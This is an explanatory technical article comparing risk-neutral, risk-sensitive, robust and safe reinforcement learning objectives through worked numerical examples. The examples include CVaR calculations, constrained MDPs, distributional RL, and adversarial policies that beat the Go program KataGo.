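# Choosing between risk-neutral, risk-sensitive, robust and safe reinforcement learning

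## Four objectives and one decision on which they disagree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, observes the result and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots, investment portfolios, drug dosing and the training of chatbots.

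Standard, or risk-neutral, reinforcement learning is designed to maximise average reward. But a strategy that makes a small gain every time can have the same average as one that makes large gains and occasionally a ruinous loss, so researchers have developed three alternatives. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives bad outcomes more weight. Robust reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that still works if the designer's model of the environment is wrong. Safe reinforcement learning still aims to maximise the average but sets separate limits on harmful events.

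Choosing between these objectives comes before choosing an algorithm. Two teams with the same data, the same simulator and a perfect optimiser can still train different agents if their objectives differ.

### Decisions, returns and two kinds of uncertainty

Nearly all of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice that came out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The two states are a high battery and a low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. If it searches on a low battery, the battery stays low with probability β and runs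 flat with probability 1 − β. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time it has to be rescued with a flat battery. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is one policy for the robot, and "always search" is another.

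The return, G, is the total reward that a policy collects in one run:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, a day on which the robot collects twelve cans and needs two rescues has a return of 12 − 6 = 6. The next day, under the same policy, the return might be 15, so a policy has a distribution of returns. *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) defines the return as a random variable and the "value" used in conventional reinforcement learning as its expectation. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) is a book about the distribution of returns.

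A return can be unpredictable because of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that remains even when the model is known exactly, such as whether today's search will drain the robot's battery. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model is true, such as not knowing β. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) uses dice to distinguish an agent's uncertainty about the underlying probabilities from its uncertainty about the next roll. As *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) makes explicit, more information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

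How quickly that happens depends on the problem. *Safe RL*, a summer-school tutorial (Petrik, 2023), uses the example of a farmer deciding which pesticide to apply and how much. The reward is the value of the crop minus the cost of the pesticide. Uncertainty about temperature and rain is aleatoric, while uncertainty about how the pests respond to the chemicals is epistemic. Because one run takes a year, no reliable simulator exists, and a failed crop can be catastrophic, the farmer will act under epistemic uncertainty for a long time.

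In practice, engineers train an agent on a nominal model, the model or simulator they consider the best single guess about the world. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how the two uncertainties are related. Under one model, returns vary by chance, and their average is the policy's single value. If several models are possible, the policy has a different value under each, and the spread of those values reflects the epistemic uncertainty.

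An environment is stationary if its transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time. The rules of chess are stationary, but a robot that collects soda cans in an office faces a nonstationary environment if the staff gradually give up soda. A changing environment and an unknown one are separate problems. In the robust setting of Petrik's tutorial, for instance, the model is unknown but does not change.

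### The four objectives as formulas

The risk-neutral objective is the shortest:

maximise E[G]

E[G] is the expected return, the average over all the runs that might happen. Sutton and Barto's chapter states the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Petrik's farm example challenges this with three policies that each yield an average profit of $1,000 a season but with very different spreads, so expected profit cannot separate them. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that profit was the wrong reward, since it leaves out the harm ruin does to the farmer beyond the lost money. That reply is fair, but it leaves the designer to put a number on that harm. The other three objectives are partly ways of expressing the concern about ruin more directly.

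Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with something else:

maximise ρ(G)

The symbol ρ stands for a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number. A common choice is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR at 10%, for example, is the average return over the worst tenth. Some authors compute CVaR on losses instead, and some write 90% where α is 10%. Under the definition used here, a higher CVaR is better. *R2L* (2025) also lists quantiles of the return and entropic risk, a measure built on the exponential of the return.

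Robust reinforcement learning keeps the average but doubts the model:

maximise the minimum, over all models P in U, of E_P[G]

U is the uncertainty set, the set of models under which the policy must perform well, and E_P[G] is the expected return if P is the true model. The designer finds each policy's lowest expected return across the models in U and picks the policy for which this value is highest. This objective still averages over the randomness within each model and takes the worst case only over the choice of model.

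Safe reinforcement learning, in its most common mathematical form, adds a condition:

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

C is the total cost of a run, measured by a signal separate from the reward, such as the number of collisions, and d is the limit on the average of C. An MDP with such limits is called a constrained MDP, or CMDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) contrasts risk-sensitive methods, which change the criterion, with constraint-based methods, which keep the criterion and restrict which policies are allowed.

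The vocabulary is not uniform. Petrik uses "safe RL" as the umbrella term for both risk-averse and robust methods, and his tutorial hardly touches constraints. The formulas are also related. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, one can rewrite the constrained problem as a worst-case problem. The four objectives can still lead to four different decisions, as a small example shows.

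### Four policies and four choices

Suppose an operator has four policies and must deploy one, without retraining or mixing them. The figures are invented, and returns are in points. An "incident" is an event the operator has forbidden, such as a robot entering a closed corridor. A separate log records incidents, which do not affect the reward. The operator has a nominal model and a second, "shifted" model, which describes less favourable conditions that might be the true ones.

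| Policy | Returns, nominal model | Mean, nominal | CVaR at 10%, nominal | Returns, shifted model | Mean, shifted | Incident rate, nominal | Incident rate, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 90 | 0 | 100 (75%) or −100 (25%) | 50 | 5% | 15% |
| B | 80 (90%) or 40 (10%) | 76 | 40 | 80 (50%) or −50 (50%) | 15 | 2% | 10% |
| C | 70 (90%) or 20 (10%) | 65 | 20 | 70 (80%) or 20 (20%) | 60 | 3% | 5% |
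| D | 60 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 55 | 10 | 60 (70%) or 10 (30%) | 45 | 0.5% | 2% |

A risk-neutral operator compares only the nominal means. The mean for policy A is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−100) = 95 − 5 = 90. For B it is 72 + 4 = 76, for C it is 63 + 2 = 65, and for D it is 54 + 1 = 55. The operator therefore chooses A, whose mean is 14 points higher than the next best, even though one run in twenty ends at −100.

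An operator who maximises CVaR at 10% compares the policies by their average outcome over the worst tenth of runs. Policy A's bad outcome has a probability of 5%, so it makes up only half of that tenth. The other half consists of ordinary runs at 100, so the average is (0.05 × (−100) + 0.05 × 100) / 0.10 = 0. For the other three policies, the bad outcome makes up exactly the worst tenth, so the averages are 40, 20 and 10, and the operator chooses policy B.

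The case of policy A is a trap for anyone who uses the popular shortcut for CVaR, which is to average all returns at or below the 10% quantile. Petrik warns that the shortcut fails when the return can take only a few separate values. A return of at least 100 has a probability of 95%, so the quantile is 100, "at or below 100" covers every run, and the shortcut gives 90, the plain mean. The form he gives as correct is

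CVaR_α(G) = the largest value, over all numbers z, of z − E[max(z − G, 0)] / α

For policy A, the maximum lies at z = 100. The expected shortfall below 100 is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the maximum value is 100 − 10 / 0.10 = 0, as before.

The ranking by CVaR also depends on the level α, the share of worst runs the operator averages over. Policies A and B tie at about 66.7 when α = 30%, and A ranks first again above that level. At 100%, CVaR is the mean. Policies C and D never rank first, because B's good and bad outcomes are both better than theirs and have the same probabilities. No risk measure that prefers more return to less can therefore rank C or D above B in the nominal model, however risk-averse it is. Any reason to deploy C or D has to come from outside the nominal distribution of returns.

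One such reason is doubt about the model. Let the uncertainty set contain the nominal and shifted models. In the shifted model, policy A averages 75 − 25 = 50, B 40 − 25 = 15, C 56 + 4 = 60, and D 42 + 3 = 45. Every policy does worse there than in the nominal model, so these figures are each policy's lowest mean across the set. A robust operator chooses the policy whose lowest mean is highest, and therefore deploys policy C.

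Policy B, the cautious choice under CVaR, comes last here because the shifted model contains an outcome of −50 that does not occur in the nominal model. Weighting the tail of a distribution protects only against bad outcomes that the distribution includes.

The robust choice is only as sensible as the set of models behind it. If the set contains only the nominal model, the robust objective reduces to the risk-neutral one and policy A wins. A would also win under a milder shift, because its mean is 100 − 200q when its bad outcome has probability q, which exceeds policy C's 60 as long as q is below 20%. A loses here because the operator's set includes a second model with q at 25%, which someone had to judge plausible.

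Finally, suppose that the operator accepts incidents in at most 1% of runs. Let the cost be 1 for a run with an incident and 0 otherwise, so that its expected value is the incident rate and d is 0.01. The nominal incident rates of policies A to D are 5%, 2%, 3% and 0.5%. Only D meets the limit, so the operator chooses it although its mean is the lowest of the four. With a limit of 2%, B would also qualify, and the operator would choose it for its higher mean of 76. With a limit of 5%, the operator would choose A. The operator would not choose C under any limit on nominal incidents, because B has fewer incidents and a higher mean.

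The CVaR choice has a nominal mean 14 points lower than policy A's, the robust choice 25 points lower and the safe choice 35 points lower. Whether any of these reductions is worthwhile depends on what the points and the incidents represent, which the table doesn't show.

The objectives also require different knowledge. The expected return is one number per policy. CVaR requires the bad tail of the distribution, where data are usually scarce. The robust choice requires a set of alternative models, and the safe choice requires a record of incidents kept separately from the reward. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) argues more generally that how an agent should represent uncertainty depends on its objective and on what it knows. It shows that in a known environment, a risk-neutral agent needs the full probability distribution over the unknown state, while a risk-averse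 agent can do equally well with a set of plausible states and a worst-case rule. When the environment is unknown, the agent can use additional tools, such as optimisation against a set of candidate distributions.

### The usual assignment of objectives to domains

*A Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Hosni and Asuai, preprint, January 2026) offers practitioners a simple rule for matching each objective to a kind of application. It reviews literature from 2018 to 2024 and names the domains that Hosni and Asuai consider ideal for each approach.

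| Objective | Domains in the preprint's comparison table | Domains in its text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Games, recommendation systems | Low-risk, high-volume settings in general |
| Risk-sensitive | Financial portfolios | Financial portfolios |
| Safe | Autonomous driving, medical dosing | Autonomous driving, medical treatment planning |
| Robust | None (the row breaks off in mid-phrase) | Vehicle navigation in unstructured environments, cybersecurity |

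Hosni and Asuai hold that average performance matters more than deviations from it in games and recommendations. Portfolios suit a risk measure because their randomness can be quantified and their tail risks measured. Driving and dosing involve hard constraints that the agent must not break, even while learning. Robust methods suit problems where the dynamics are unknown or an adversary interferes.

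Hosni and Asuai's preprint has not been peer reviewed. They argue from the general character of each domain, without experiments comparing the objectives within a domain, so their pairings are best read as claims that need testing. Some of the pairings also conflict with the rest of the text. Hosni and Asuai write that risk-sensitive methods assume a stationary environment but describe financial markets as non-stationary, which makes portfolios an odd example for those methods. They also credit safe methods, listing constrained MDPs first, with "hard safety guarantees". A limit on E[C] is a weaker guarantee, since policy D satisfies the 1% limit and still has an incident in one of every two hundred runs.

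Driving appears under safe methods in the comparison table and under robust methods in the text. Both placements may be reasonable, since a car faces both firm rules and unfamiliar conditions, and Hosni and Asuai expect the most from hybrid methods. But this is incomplete advice for an engineer. Among the four policies, following the robust entry leads to policy C and following the safe entry leads to policy D. An engineer who combined the two by requiring that, in both models, at most 1% of runs have an incident would have to reject all four.

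## Expected return and why most games suit it

Hosni and Asuai pair games with risk-neutral reinforcement learning, which is a claim about what a designer should want. Designers also have a practical reason to choose expected return, because it is much easier to optimise than the alternatives. The two reasons need separate treatment because an objective can be easy to optimise and still be wrong for the job.

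### Why the mean is easy to optimise

The average return of a long run splits into single steps. Let V(s) be the highest expected return the agent can get from state s onwards. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates this value to the values of the states that can come next:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the average immediate reward for action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

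For the robot that collects soda cans, suppose that γ = 0.9 and a high battery is worth 10 points of future return. On a low battery, recharging earns nothing now and leads to a high battery, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Suppose also that searching is equally likely to find one can and leave the battery low or to end in a rescue and a full charge. If a low battery is worth 9, the first outcome is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 and the second −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6, for an average of 7.55. The robot should therefore recharge, which confirms that a low battery is worth 9. An algorithm can find all the values without comparing whole days of work, by starting from rough guesses and applying the equation repeatedly until they stop changing.

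This is possible because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. CVaR has no such property, since the worst tenth of days does not consist of the worst tenth of each hour. Methods that solve a problem step by step are called dynamic programming, and *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies exactly which statistics of the return they can evaluate and optimise.

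The agent also needs no memory. The right-hand side of the equation depends only on the current state, so in a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, some fixed rule that maps states to actions does as well as any policy that remembers the past. Discounting matters here. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (2024), a critique of an article by the statistician David Blackwell, notes that his results for discounted problems do not extend in general to undiscounted problems with non-negative rewards.

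Other objectives can require memory even with discounting. Suppose the robot's operator cares only about whether the day's return reaches 10. With an hour left, whether a risky search is worthwhile depends on how many cans the robot already has, which the battery level does not show. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restores memoryless policies for many such objectives by adding a simple statistic, called "stock", to the state.

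Finally, the mean is easy to learn from samples. Large problems have too many states to solve exactly, so engineers use sampled runs to adjust the parameters of a neural network. This requires the gradient, the rate at which the objective changes as each parameter changes. Suppose a policy picks action 1 with probability p and action 2 otherwise, and the actions return 10 and 4. The mean return is 10p + 4(1 − p), so its gradient with respect to p is 6. A standard estimate from one run is 10/p if the agent picked action 1 and −4/(1 − p) if it picked action 2. At p = 0.5 these are 20 and −8. Both are far from 6, but the actions are equally likely, so the estimate is 6 on average. An estimate whose average equals the true value is called unbiased, and its errors cancel over many runs.

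Estimates of the tail are less reliable. Policy A in the earlier table returns 100 in 95% of runs and −100 in the rest, so its CVaR at 10% is 0. If an operator estimates this CVaR by taking the worst of ten runs, about 60% of such batches contain no bad run and give 100, while the others give −100. The estimates average about 20, so the policy looks safer than it is. Larger batches reduce the error but require more data.

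### When the mean is also the right objective

The usual argument that the mean is the right objective, and not just a convenient one, is that the policy will be run many times. Over 100 runs, policy A has an expected total of 9,000 points, against 7,600 for the more cautious policy B. A's total falls below 7,600 only if at least 13 runs go badly. The expected number of bad runs is 5, and the chance of 13 or more is well under 1%. An operator who will make 100 runs and cares about the total has little reason to choose B.

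The argument depends on three conditions. First, outcomes must add up, so that a good run makes up for a bad one. Wealth does not work this way when gains and losses compound. Second, losses must be bounded, and not so rare and large that the sampled average misses them, as it can with road accidents. Third, the only consequence of a failure must be having to start another run. If the first −100 bankrupts the operator, the other runs never happen and their average is irrelevant. Petrik's farmer, who has one harvest a year and could lose the farm, does not meet this last condition.

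Expected return suits training in a game well because a program can play millions of games in a simulator, a lost game has no effect on the next one, and the worst result is a loss. The simulator also reproduces the game's rules exactly, so only the opponent's behavior has to be guessed. Few simulators of roads or patients are that accurate.

### A chance of winning as the reward

Board games have a further property that makes the mean suitable. Let the reward be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, paid at the end, with no discounting. The expected return is then

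E[G] = 1 × P(win) + 0 × P(loss) = P(win)

If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, an agent that maximises its mean reward also maximises its chance of winning. It is risk-neutral about wins, but how much risk it takes with points depends on the score.

Suppose a Go player has one important decision left. A solid move gains 3 points for certain. An invasion has a 40% chance of gaining 20 points and a 60% chance of losing 10, so it gains 8 − 6 = 2 points on average.

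| Position before the move | Solid move | Invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points behind | Loses by 2; 0% chance of winning | Wins by 15 or loses by 15; 40% chance of winning |
| 5 points ahead | Wins by 8; 100% chance of winning | Wins by 25 or loses by 5; 40% chance of winning |

A player who maximises the average margin prefers the solid move in both positions, because it gains one more point on average, but this move always loses when the player is behind. A player who maximises the chance of winning invades when behind and plays solidly when ahead. No one has to program this switch or choose a level of risk aversion, because the player can see the score from the board and is rewarded only for winning.

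Risk aversion would add nothing here. With only two possible returns, the probability of winning determines the whole distribution, so no risk measure that favours higher returns can rank a policy above one that wins more often. Risk aversion could even do harm. CVaR at 10% is 0 for every policy that loses at least a tenth of its games, so a policy that wins 20% of the time would get the same score as one that wins 80%.

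The best-known successes of reinforcement learning used this reward. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Its successor AlphaZero, published in 2018, reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaZero's neural network as having one output that proposes moves and another that estimates the win rate. A tree search uses both to choose moves while the program plays against itself. Training then adjusts the network so that its proposals match the results of the search and its estimates match the outcomes of the games, and the improved network plays the next round.

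KataGo, an open-source Go program first published in 2019, uses the same approach. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values at roughly 18 points. Shin's impression, as translated in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), was that "it doesn't take desperate risks." This is awkward for the argument about the trailing player, since a program that maximises its chance of winning should take risks when it starts so far behind.

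A likely explanation is that KataGo's estimates assume an opponent as strong as itself, because it learns them by predicting who wins its games against itself (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). A trick that a tired human might miss would fail against such an opponent, so it would not raise the estimated chance of winning. If so, the objective is sound, but the program applies it to the wrong opponent. Three games and one player's impression are thin evidence, though, and Shin's estimated chance of winning never dropped below 95% in the deciding game, so there may have been few gambles worth taking.

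Shin had planned to protect his lead by fighting as little as possible, but in the second game he attacked a large group of KataGo's stones. KataGo calculated that the attack lowered his chance of winning. He won by 4.5 points.

### Learning the distribution but acting on the mean

Some of the strongest video-game agents of the late 2010s learned the whole distribution of returns, which can look like a step towards risk sensitivity. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced one of these agents, C51, which represents the return from each state and action as probabilities over a fixed list of possible values.

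The learning rule resembles the Bellman equation, with random variables in place of averages. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes it, in slightly simplified notation, as

Z(s, a) = R + γ Z(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest E[Z(s′, a′)]

Z(s, a) is the random return after taking action a in state s, and the equals sign means the two sides have the same distribution. The next action a* is the one with the highest mean. If two actions have the same mean but one has a tail of ruinous returns, this rule doesn't distinguish between them, even though the learned distribution includes that tail.

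The gains in score were large but uneven. On the Atari game Asterix, C51 scored 406,211 points, while a human player scored 8,503 and DQN, an earlier agent that learned only average returns, scored 4,359. On Bank Heist, C51 scored 976, about the same as DQN's successor DDQN at 1,031 and well below the 1,503 of another agent that did not model the distribution of returns. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) then replaced C51's fixed list of values with learned quantiles of the return. The resulting agent, QR-DQN, significantly outperformed C51 on the Atari games.

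*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considered it hard to dispute that learning a whole distribution of returns helps in practice, even when the agent uses only the mean, but found little theory to explain why. One suggestion was that a distribution gives a neural network a more stable target to learn from. Marthe and colleagues proved that ordinary dynamic programming can already handle exactly any statistic of the return that distributional methods can optimise, and they attribute the benefit to other things, notably stability. (The method that adds "stock" to the state gets around this limit by changing the state.) Installing a distributional algorithm therefore doesn't make an agent cautious unless the rule that selects the action changes as well.

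### KataGo and opponents who adapt

If expected return suits games well, a program far stronger than any human in even games should be hard to beat. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies while planning, but could not see the network's weights.

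The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A hard-coded rule against premature passing stopped this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture. Human amateurs beat the adversary, but one of the researchers, a Go expert, copied its strategy and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

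KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after it was trained further, it won nearly half. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences. In the first, an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which is good at local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

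The table shows how often adversaries beat each version. "Visits" measure how much KataGo or its replacement searches before each move. According to Tseng and colleagues, the December 2023 KataGo needs at least 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

| Program under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
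| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Defender after nine rounds | Repeated training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
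| New Go program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The adversaries and the amounts of search differ, so the figures don't cleanly rank the defences, and the 72% comes from only 50 games. But in every row, a newly trained adversary wins far more often than such a weak player should. The 91% attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, without using a ring. It needed 6% of KataGo's training compute.

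The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary, using less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games against the defender from the nine rounds at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but each defence failed to generalise to the next variant, even when a human would hardly notice the difference. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

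Ju and colleagues report a more encouraging result with a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the probability that the ring attack succeeds from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang's team, so the attacker could not adapt to the new network, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried also looked good against old attacks.

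The opponent's behaviour is part of the model, since it determines which position the agent faces next. Self-play trains the agent on a nominal model in which the opponent plays like the agent itself. The adversary's play defines a different model, which someone selected because the agent does badly under it. A robust objective would maximise the chance of winning against the worst opponent in a set. Giving more weight to lost games would not have helped KataGo, because its training games hardly ever contained this kind of loss.

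The optimiser, rather than expected return, may be at fault here. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so a perfect player would not be vulnerable to rings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but their results show that a real system can beat every ordinary opponent and still be far from that ideal. After ruling out the convolutional network as the cause, Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause, because a program that plays only against its own style may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

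How much this matters depends on whom the program will play. Suppose a Go program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against opponents who use the ring attack. If one opponent in a thousand uses the attack, the overall win rate is still about 98.9%, and an amateur who uses the program for practice is no worse off. If there is prize money and half the opponents have learned the attack, the win rate drops to 51%. This can happen even when the stakes of each game are low, because opponents study the program and choose their play accordingly, as Shin did by legitimate means for months before his match.

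### Recommendation systems

Hosni and Asuai's other low-stakes example is recommendation, where a program suggests videos, products or articles and receives a reward when someone clicks or buys. It is reasonable to call a single suggestion low-stakes, because the program makes an enormous number of them, clicks add up, and a bad suggestion usually wastes only a moment of someone's attention.

The risk-neutral label is easier to dispute when we consider individual users. Suppose one policy gives 99% of users 1 point each and takes 50 points from each of the remaining 1%, while another gives everyone 0.4. A risk-neutral operator would choose the first because its mean is higher, at 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. Repeating the policy doesn't help the users who lose, since the same people may lose every day and other people's gains do not compensate them. If the reward counts only clicks, their losses may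 not appear in the average at all. Sellers who learn to game the ranking also adapt to whatever policy the operator uses, as KataGo's opponents did. An operator can reasonably use the mean to choose between two film posters, but for a feed of health advice, the operator also needs to check who bears the losses and whether the reward records them.

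## Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

If later gains do not make up for rare losses, a designer can replace the average return with a risk measure. The choice matters because some popular measures still favour policy A from the earlier table, which loses 100 points in one run out of twenty.

### Four ways to penalise bad returns

The simplest option is to subtract a penalty for variance:

maximise E[G] − k × Var(G)

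Var(G) is the average squared distance of the return from its mean, and k sets how much mean return the designer will give up to reduce this variance. In the nominal model, policy A returns 100 or −100, with a variance of 1,900. Policy B returns 80 or 40, with a variance of 144. With k = 0.01, A scores 90 − 19 = 71 and B scores 76 − 1.4 = 74.6, so the operator chooses B.

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends this objective for manufacturing, where engineers already think in terms of process variability and want a single setting to adjust. Most earlier methods train a second neural network to estimate the variance, but Panda and colleagues instead use statistics that track the agent's own value estimates and need little compute. In a case study of superconductor manufacturing, they report a 74% reduction in the variability of the critical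 current, a measure of product quality, and a 63% reduction in the standard deviation of the return. However, their statistics measure how much the value estimates move during training, which is only a proxy for how much returns vary, because an estimate can settle even if the action's results remain erratic.

A variance penalty also penalizes returns above the mean. Suppose one policy always returns 0 and another returns 0 or 100 with equal probability. The second policy never does worse than the first, and its mean is 50. But its variance is 2,500, so an operator who maximizes the mean minus k times the variance would reject it for any k above 0.02.

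Entropic risk avoids this problem by using an exponential:

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

As G falls, exp(−βG) grows quickly, so low returns dominate the average. When β is close to zero, entropic risk is close to the mean, and as β grows, it approaches the worst possible return. At β = 0.1, policy A scores −70.0 and policy B scores 61.5. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so without discounting, a program can compute entropic risk one step at a time. However, Panda and colleagues point out that β has no direct meaning in terms of variance and that the values can grow large enough to cause numerical problems.

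Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the highest value such that at most a fraction α of a policy's runs return less. Policy A's VaR at the 10% level is 100, because only 5% of its runs return less than that. It would still be 100 if the bad outcome were −1,000,000 instead of −100.

CVaR, which banking regulators use under the name expected shortfall, takes the size of those losses into account. With b as the threshold, the formula given earlier reads:

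CVaR_α(G) = the maximum over b of b − E[(b − G)₊] / α

Here (b − G)₊ is the shortfall of the return G below b, or zero if G is above b. The maximum occurs when b equals the VaR, so CVaR does not depend on how far returns exceed the VaR.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Choice | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 76 | A | Yes |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | 71.0 | 74.6 | B | No |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 72.3 | 75.2 | B | No |
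| VaR at 10% | 100 | 80 | A | No |
| CVaR at 10% | 0 | 40 | B | Yes |

A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions. If one policy's return is never lower than another's, its score must not be lower either. Adding a fixed amount to every return must add that amount to the score. Doubling every return must double the score. The score of the sum of two returns must be at least the sum of their separate scores, so diversification is never penalized.

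The lottery shows that the variance penalty can give a policy a lower score even when its returns are never lower, which breaks the first condition. VaR breaks the condition on sums, because it can score a total below the sum of the separate scores. At α = 5%, one run of policy A has a VaR of 100, so two runs scored separately add up to 200. But the chance that at least one of two independent runs goes badly is 9.75%, so the VaR of their total is 0. An operator who relied on VaR would conclude that pooling independent risks is dangerous. With CVaR at 5%, two runs scored separately add up to −200, at −100 each, while their total scores −10, so pooling helps. An agent that maximises VaR at 5% also has no reason to avoid a 4% chance of disaster.

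Entropic risk is not coherent either, as *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) notes. Doubling the returns does not double the score, so an operator who switches from dollars to cents has to divide β by 100 to keep the same preferences. This seems like a milder fault, since it can be reasonable to be more cautious when the stakes are larger.

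### Applying the measure once or at every step

A designer also has to decide when to apply the measure. Static risk applies it once, to the total return:

maximise ρ(R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …)

Dynamic risk applies it at every step to what is still to come:

maximise ρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + γρ(R₃ + …)))

Static and dynamic CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries a day, each of which independently earns 10 points with probability 90% and nothing otherwise. The mean daily total is 90 points. In the worst tenth of days, the robot fails an average of about 2.8 deliveries, so the static CVaR at 10% is about 72. The dynamic CVaR at 10% is 0, because the worst tenth of outcomes for each delivery is a failure. The total is 0 only if all ten deliveries fail, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

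Mortensen and Talebi regard static and dynamic risk as different modelling choices. Static risk can let the agent enter dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole run stays under control, which may be unacceptable in a safety-critical system. Dynamic risk controls the risk at each step, which may be what the designer wants or far too conservative. It also keeps a version of the Bellman equation, with the risk measure ρ in place of the average over next states, so the best policy needs no memory.

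### Why a static CVaR policy may need a memory

Suppose a robot earns 0 or 20 points in the morning, with equal probability. At noon it is in the same state either way and must choose between a safe job worth 10 points and a gamble that pays 30 or 0 with equal probability. The operator wants to maximise the static CVaR at 50%, the average over the worse half of days.

| Rule for the afternoon | Possible totals | CVaR at 50% |
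|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe job | 10 (50%), 30 (50%) | 10 |
| Always gamble | 0, 20, 30 or 50 (25% each) | 10 |
| Gamble only after a good morning | 10 (50%), 20 (25%), 50 (25%) | 10 |
| Gamble only after a bad morning | 0 (25%), 30 (75%) | 15 |

The best rule depends on the morning's earnings, which the state at noon does not include. Choosing at random doesn't help a robot without memory, because a mixture of the two memoryless rules also scores at most 10.

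The example also illustrates time inconsistency, where the best plan at the start can stop looking best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. After a bad morning, the plan is to gamble. But if the robot applies CVaR at 50% to the afternoon alone, the gamble scores 0 and the safe job scores 10, so it takes the safe job and the day's CVaR drops to 10. A robot that uses dynamic CVaR plans to take the safe job from the start. Static CVaR is easier to interpret because it describes whole days, but some operators may be uncomfortable with a robot that gambles to recover its losses.

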